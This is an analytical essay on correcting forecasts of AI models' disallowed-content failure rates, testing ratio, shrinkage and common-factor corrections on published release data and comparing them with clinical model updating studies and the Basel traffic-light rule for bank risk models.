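Multiplying a forecast by its own observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) always makes it match the outcomes exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the correction works. The correction has to predict outcomes that the developer didn't use to make it. Williams and colleagues published forecasts and outcomes for nine categories of disallowed content across three releases, which is enough for a small test. We can calculate the corrections from the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 data and test them on GPT-5.4.

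For harassment, the observed rate was 1.82 times the forecast with GPT-5.1 and 1.92 times with GPT-5.2. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 turns by the geometric mean of these ratios, 1.87, gives 68.3, which is much closer to the observed 63.4.

The table repeats this calculation for all nine categories and adds two milder corrections. All the corrections are new calculations from OpenAI's published rates, not OpenAI's own. Rates are per 100,000 turns. The *a* = 10 column applies the first shrinkage formula to each category's failures pooled over both earlier releases, assuming 200,000 turns per release. The next column multiplies every forecast by 1.38, the geometric mean of all 18 earlier ratios.

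| Category | GPT-5.4 forecast | Own average ratio | Shrunk, *a* = 10 | Common factor | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 36.5 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 50.2 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 27.6 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 12.3 |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 127.4 | 125.3 | 126.7 | 110.2 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 17.0 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
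| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 16.5 | 11.4 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 37.4 | 30.9 | 21.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Typical error (geometric mean) | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.48 | 1.41 | |

Correcting each category by its own average ratio made the forecasts worse overall. Four moved closer to the outcome and five moved away, and the typical error rose from a factor of 1.48 to 1.62. The correction more than doubled the forecast for violent wrongdoing, which had been exactly right, and nearly doubled the self-harm forecast, which was already too high.

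The correction ratio for self-harm was 0.89 for GPT-5.1 and 3.85 for GPT-5.2, but the second figure is based on a forecast of only 1.3 per 100,000. Two cases in 200,000 simulated replies would produce that forecast after smoothing, so one or two more cases would have changed the ratio a great deal.

Shrinkage brought the typical error back down to 1.48, which was no improvement on the raw forecasts. About two-thirds of the reduction in error came from pooling the counts, which gives less weight to ratios with very small forecasts, and one-third came from the pull towards 1. The pull is weak when counts are larger. For example, violent wrongdoing had 89 observed failures against 41 expected, and an *a* of 10 lowers its correction only from 2.18 to 1.95.

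The counts make the evidence look stronger than it is, because all of one release's failures share the same simulation, graders and few weeks of use. Two releases are therefore closer to two observations than to 89. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, a category's ratio changed by a factor of 2.4 on average. The nine categories' average ratios differ by less than such changes alone would produce, so these data give no general reason to think that each category has its own lasting bias, though harassment may be an exception.

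The evidence is better for a bias that all nine forecasts share. The geometric mean of their ratios was 1.33 for GPT-5.1, 1.42 for GPT-5.2 and 1.34 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues suspect that their simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most where rates hardly change between models. Applying the common factor moved six of the nine forecasts closer to the outcome and lowered the typical error to 1.41.

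However, most of that gain comes from one category, extremism. Across the other eight, the typical error falls only from 1.32 to 1.31. The common factor is also the best of three corrections tried on the same outcomes, so it needs to be tested on a later model. OpenAI has since changed its simulation software, and a factor estimated with the old software may not work with the new version.

### What medical researchers found when they updated models

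Hospitals have been recalibrating predictive models for longer than AI developers have. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will survive for 28 days. They built the models on data from 7,346 patients from early in the pandemic and applied them to 25,677 later patients. Survival rose from 77% in the earlier groups to 89% in the later one, so the original models came to overestimate the risk of death.

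Ranking accuracy barely fell. The hospital group's own model had an AUROC of 0.772 in the first test and 0.758 on the later patients, but its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

The researchers then set the models to update automatically whenever the calibration error exceeded 3 points. They measured the error in a window of 2,000 patients, which they moved forward 500 patients at a time.

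| Update to the hospital group's model | Calibration error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 11.9 |
| Shift the log-odds | 2.1 |
| Shift and stretch the log-odds | 1.6 |
| Re-estimate the existing predictors' weights | 1.4 |

The shift alone achieved more than 90% of the largest improvement. Levy and colleagues chose the shift-and-stretch version for this model because it needs fewer patients than re-estimation and keeps the same predictors. They picked the window length and the 3-point threshold by searching for settings that worked well, and a hospital with no earlier data couldn't do that. A window of 2,000 patients contained about 220 deaths, whereas 2,000 uses of an assistant that fails once in 1,000 uses would contain about two failures.

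#### When updating did harm

In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) also tested what happens when a model, unlike the COVID-19 models, doesn't need correcting. They simulated 600 sets of patients for each of several scenarios, updated a survival model every three months, and tested each version on the following three months.

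When the event rate stayed at 5% a year, the updated models were less well calibrated than the model that was never updated. Each update replaced a good estimate from a large sample with a noisier one from recent data. When the rate rose from 5% to 8% or fell to 2%, every updating method did better than not updating, and regular updates did better overall than a single update.

In another scenario, a new treatment changed which patients were at risk. Shifting the model's baseline risk corrected only part of the error, as expected, because the shift applies to treated and untreated patients alike. Refitting worked when there were enough events. In a harder version, where the treatment went to older patients and to a small group with another illness, there were often too few events to refit the model. In one form of the simulation, refitting was possible in only 5% of the data sets at the first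 attempt and 32% at the third. Shifting the baseline gave better results than refitting there. Bayesian updating, with the old model as the prior, did best.

The researchers also tried all three methods on the health records of a million people in the UK, predicting deaths from COVID-19 within 70 days. The table shows approximate O/Es, converted from their calibration intercepts. Each update used data from the three months before the period shown.

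| Period | No update | Baseline shifted | Refitted | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August to October 2020 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| November 2020 to January 2021 | 1.75 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| February to April 2021 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The shift's error, a factor of 24, is the clearest warning in these studies. The shift was fitted to data from late summer and early autumn, when few people were dying of COVID-19, and then used to predict the winter wave. The original model, unchanged since the spring, was off by a factor of only 1.75. Refitting and Bayesian updating did well that winter, perhaps because those versions also used regional infection rates, which a simple shift can't add. In the last period, every updated version did worse than the original model.

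An AI developer who recalibrates each month on the previous month's failures runs the same risk if the failure rate fluctuates, for instance because more students use the product in term time. If an early signal, such as the mix of tasks, changes with the failure rate, including it in the prediction is safer than repeatedly correcting the total.

### Correcting after every batch

*Online recalibration* updates the correction each time new outcomes arrive. One simple rule keeps a running factor that multiplies the original prediction:

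log(new factor) = log(old factor) + *η* × (failures observed − failures expected with the old factor)

The step size *η* sets how fast the factor changes. If the predicted count is 10 a week, the observed count is 20 and *η* is 0.02, the logarithm of the factor rises by 0.2 in the first week and the factor goes from 1 to 1.22. If failures continue at 20 a week, the factor reaches 1.73 after four weeks and then approaches 2.

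Adding up the rule over all the weeks shows what it guarantees:

total observed − total expected = [log(final factor) − log(first factor)] ÷ *η*

This holds for any pattern of failures, because it is the sum of the weekly steps. In the example the factor goes from 1 to about 2, so the corrected forecasts fall short by a total of 0.693 ÷ 0.02, or about 35 failures, however long the higher rate lasts. Without correction the shortfall would be 10 failures every week. As long as the factor stays within a limited range, the average weekly error shrinks towards zero, even if the failure rate drifts or jumps.

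The guarantee covers only the long-run total, not any single week or type of task. The forecasts can be too low for months, then too high for the next few months, and still satisfy it. The factor also always lags behind a change. A larger *η* shortens the lag but makes the factor follow random variation more closely. In this example, if the original prediction was right all along, an *η* of 0.02 typically leaves the factor wrong by about 10%. Tanner and colleagues found the same harm when the event rate was constant.

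Bayesian updating can follow changes by gradually reducing the weight of old data. Tanner and colleagues used a forgetting factor of 0.9, which increased the variance of the old estimates by about 11% at each update. With the shrinkage formula, the developer would multiply *a* + *O* and *a* + *E* by 0.9 before adding each month's counts. Failures from a year ago would then have 28% of their original weight, and the estimate would use the equivalent of about ten months of data.

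In the simulations, values from 0.5 to 0.99 all worked about equally well. Nobody has a general rule for choosing the value, and *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) lists the choice among the unsolved problems in continual updating. For a single failure rate, a developer can replay past data with several values, which takes little computation, and keep the one that best predicted each following month's rate.

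Frequent updates cause other problems. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the same person could get a different predicted risk from one day to the next, and that comparisons between hospitals require a fixed standard. Customers also need a fixed standard to compare two releases of an AI system. At the other extreme, the developers of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery score, waited 13 years to publish a second version. For most AI systems, a sensible middle course is to monitor continuously and correct the estimate only when the monitor signals a problem or the system changes.

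### After an abrupt change

Suppose an assistant failed 100 times in a million uses, then gained the ability to place orders and failed 3 times in the next 10,000.

| Weight given to the old record | Estimated failures per 10,000 uses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 0.5 to 4.4 |
| None | 3.0 | 0.6 to 8.8 |

The estimate with full weight should not be trusted, even though it is the lowest and most precise, because nearly all its data come from before the change. The developer should start a new count from the day of the change and publish the wider interval that results. A small weight can be given to the old record, which may still be relevant because the assistant answers many of the same questions as before. A weight of 1% makes the million old uses count as 10,000 uses with one failure, which is the same as setting *a* to 1 in the shrinkage formula.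 This weight suits a developer who would not be surprised if the rate doubled.

The wide interval also matters for decisions. If the operator can tolerate at most 4 failures per 10,000 uses, the new evidence does not show that the assistant is safe enough. The operator could have people approve every order until the one-sided 95% upper bound falls below 4 per 10,000. This would have taken 7,500 uses with no failures, but with the three failures so far it will take about 19,400 uses in total, provided no more occur. Failures count even if the people approving the orders catch them.

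### The Basel traffic-light rule

An organisation can keep using a doubtful forecast, rather than withdraw it, by adding a safety margin that grows as the evidence against the forecast grows. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for bank supervision, applies a detailed rule of this kind to banks that use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against trading losses.

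Each day the bank forecasts its value-at-risk, the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is an *exception*. A correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over 250 trading days, about a year. The supervisor uses the number of exceptions to set a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Increase over green |
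|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | none |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 13% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 17% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 22% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 25% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 28% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 33% |

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains why there are three zones. A correct model has a 10.8% chance of producing five or more exceptions. A model whose losses exceed the forecast twice as often as they should has a 43.9% chance of producing four or fewer. No single threshold can reliably accept the correct model and reject the inaccurate one, so the Committee uses the amber zone for results that either could produce. Amber starts at the lowest count for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many exceptions or fewer. Red starts at the lowest count for which that chance is at least 99.99%.

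Each increase is based on how much larger the forecasts would have to be to restore the 1% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If losses follow a normal distribution, the loss exceeded on 1% of days is about 1.13 times the loss exceeded on 2% of days, so the multiplier rises by 13%. The same calculation reproduces the other increases to within about one percentage point. The Committee says that concern about extreme losses, which are more common in markets than a normal distribution implies, also influenced the figures, but the figures are so close to the normal-distribution results that this concern can have had little effect.

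Several details of the bank rules would be worth copying for AI systems. A day with a missing loss figure or forecast counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by losing data. The bank must document and explain every exception. The Basel Committee's *Application guidance*, an earlier version of the rules, requires a bank in the middle zone to show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the increase.

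Supervisors may also forbid a bank to use a model that falls in the red zone. A separate test checks whether a trading desk's risk model tracks its actual positions. A desk in that test's red zone has to use a standard formula instead. The desk can return to its own model only after it reaches the green zone and has met the limit on exceptions over the previous 12 months.

Under the earlier guidance, if a major shift in the markets causes many exceptions within a short time, a supervisor might simply require the bank to update its model quickly. But the Committee allows this only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". Without that limit, every bank with ten exceptions would have an incentive to argue that conditions had changed, and an AI developer would have the same incentive.

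#### Applying the rule to a failure rate

When 10 failures are expected, the Basel boundaries put up to 14 failures in the green zone, 15 to 23 in amber, and 24 or more in red. With 18 failures, the assistant is in amber. Under the bank rule, the developer would presume the excess is real and plan for 1.8 failures per 1,000 uses, unless it could show that something else, such as a grading error, explained the count. If the count were in the red zone, the developer would also investigate at once and limit what the assistant may do.

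This figure is higher than the shrunk estimate, which with *a* = 10 would be 1.4 per 1,000. The shrunk estimate is the better forecast of how many failures will occur, and the surcharge protects against the chance that the forecast is still too low. A developer could publish the shrunk estimate and use the higher figure to decide how many reviewers to hire.

The bank rule adds no correction when the count falls in the green zone, which can easily happen even if the true failure rate is twice the forecast. An AI version would have the same weakness. With 10 failures expected and a true rate twice as high, the count would still fall in the green zone, at 14 or lower, about 10% of the time. With only 2.5 expected, as for a bank, this would happen more than 40% of the time.

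### Checking the corrected prediction

The bank's multiplier changes its capital requirement but not its loss forecast, so supervisors keep counting exceptions against the original forecast. AI developers should likewise keep every original forecast next to its corrected version, with the date, the correction and the data behind it. If the corrected figure replaces the original, nobody can later tell whether the forecasting method is improving or the corrections are hiding the same error each time.

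The monitor has to restart with the corrected rate as its prediction. Otherwise the failures that prompted the correction would stay in the running total and soon raise another alarm. Each restart adds another chance of a false alarm, so a developer who expects many corrections should divide the accepted risk of false alarms among the restarts.

The developer can check the correction only against outcomes that arrive after it. Suppose the developer raises the prediction from 1 to 1.8 failures per 1,000 uses, and the next 10,000 uses produce 16 failures. That count is about four times as probable under the corrected rate as under the original. A count of 12 would instead be about 2.6 times as probable under the original rate. Neither result would be conclusive. If the true rate is 1.8, it takes roughly 12,000 uses after the correction, on average, for the evidence to favour that rate over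 the original by 20 to 1.

If the developer updates the prediction every week, no version lasts long enough to test on its own. Jenkins and colleagues propose testing the updating procedure instead, by scoring each version on the next outcomes before using them in the following update, and adding up the scores. The developer can score the uncorrected forecast on the same outcomes. If the uncorrected forecast keeps scoring better, as it would have in Tanner and colleagues' simulation with a constant event rate, the developer should stop updating and go back to it.
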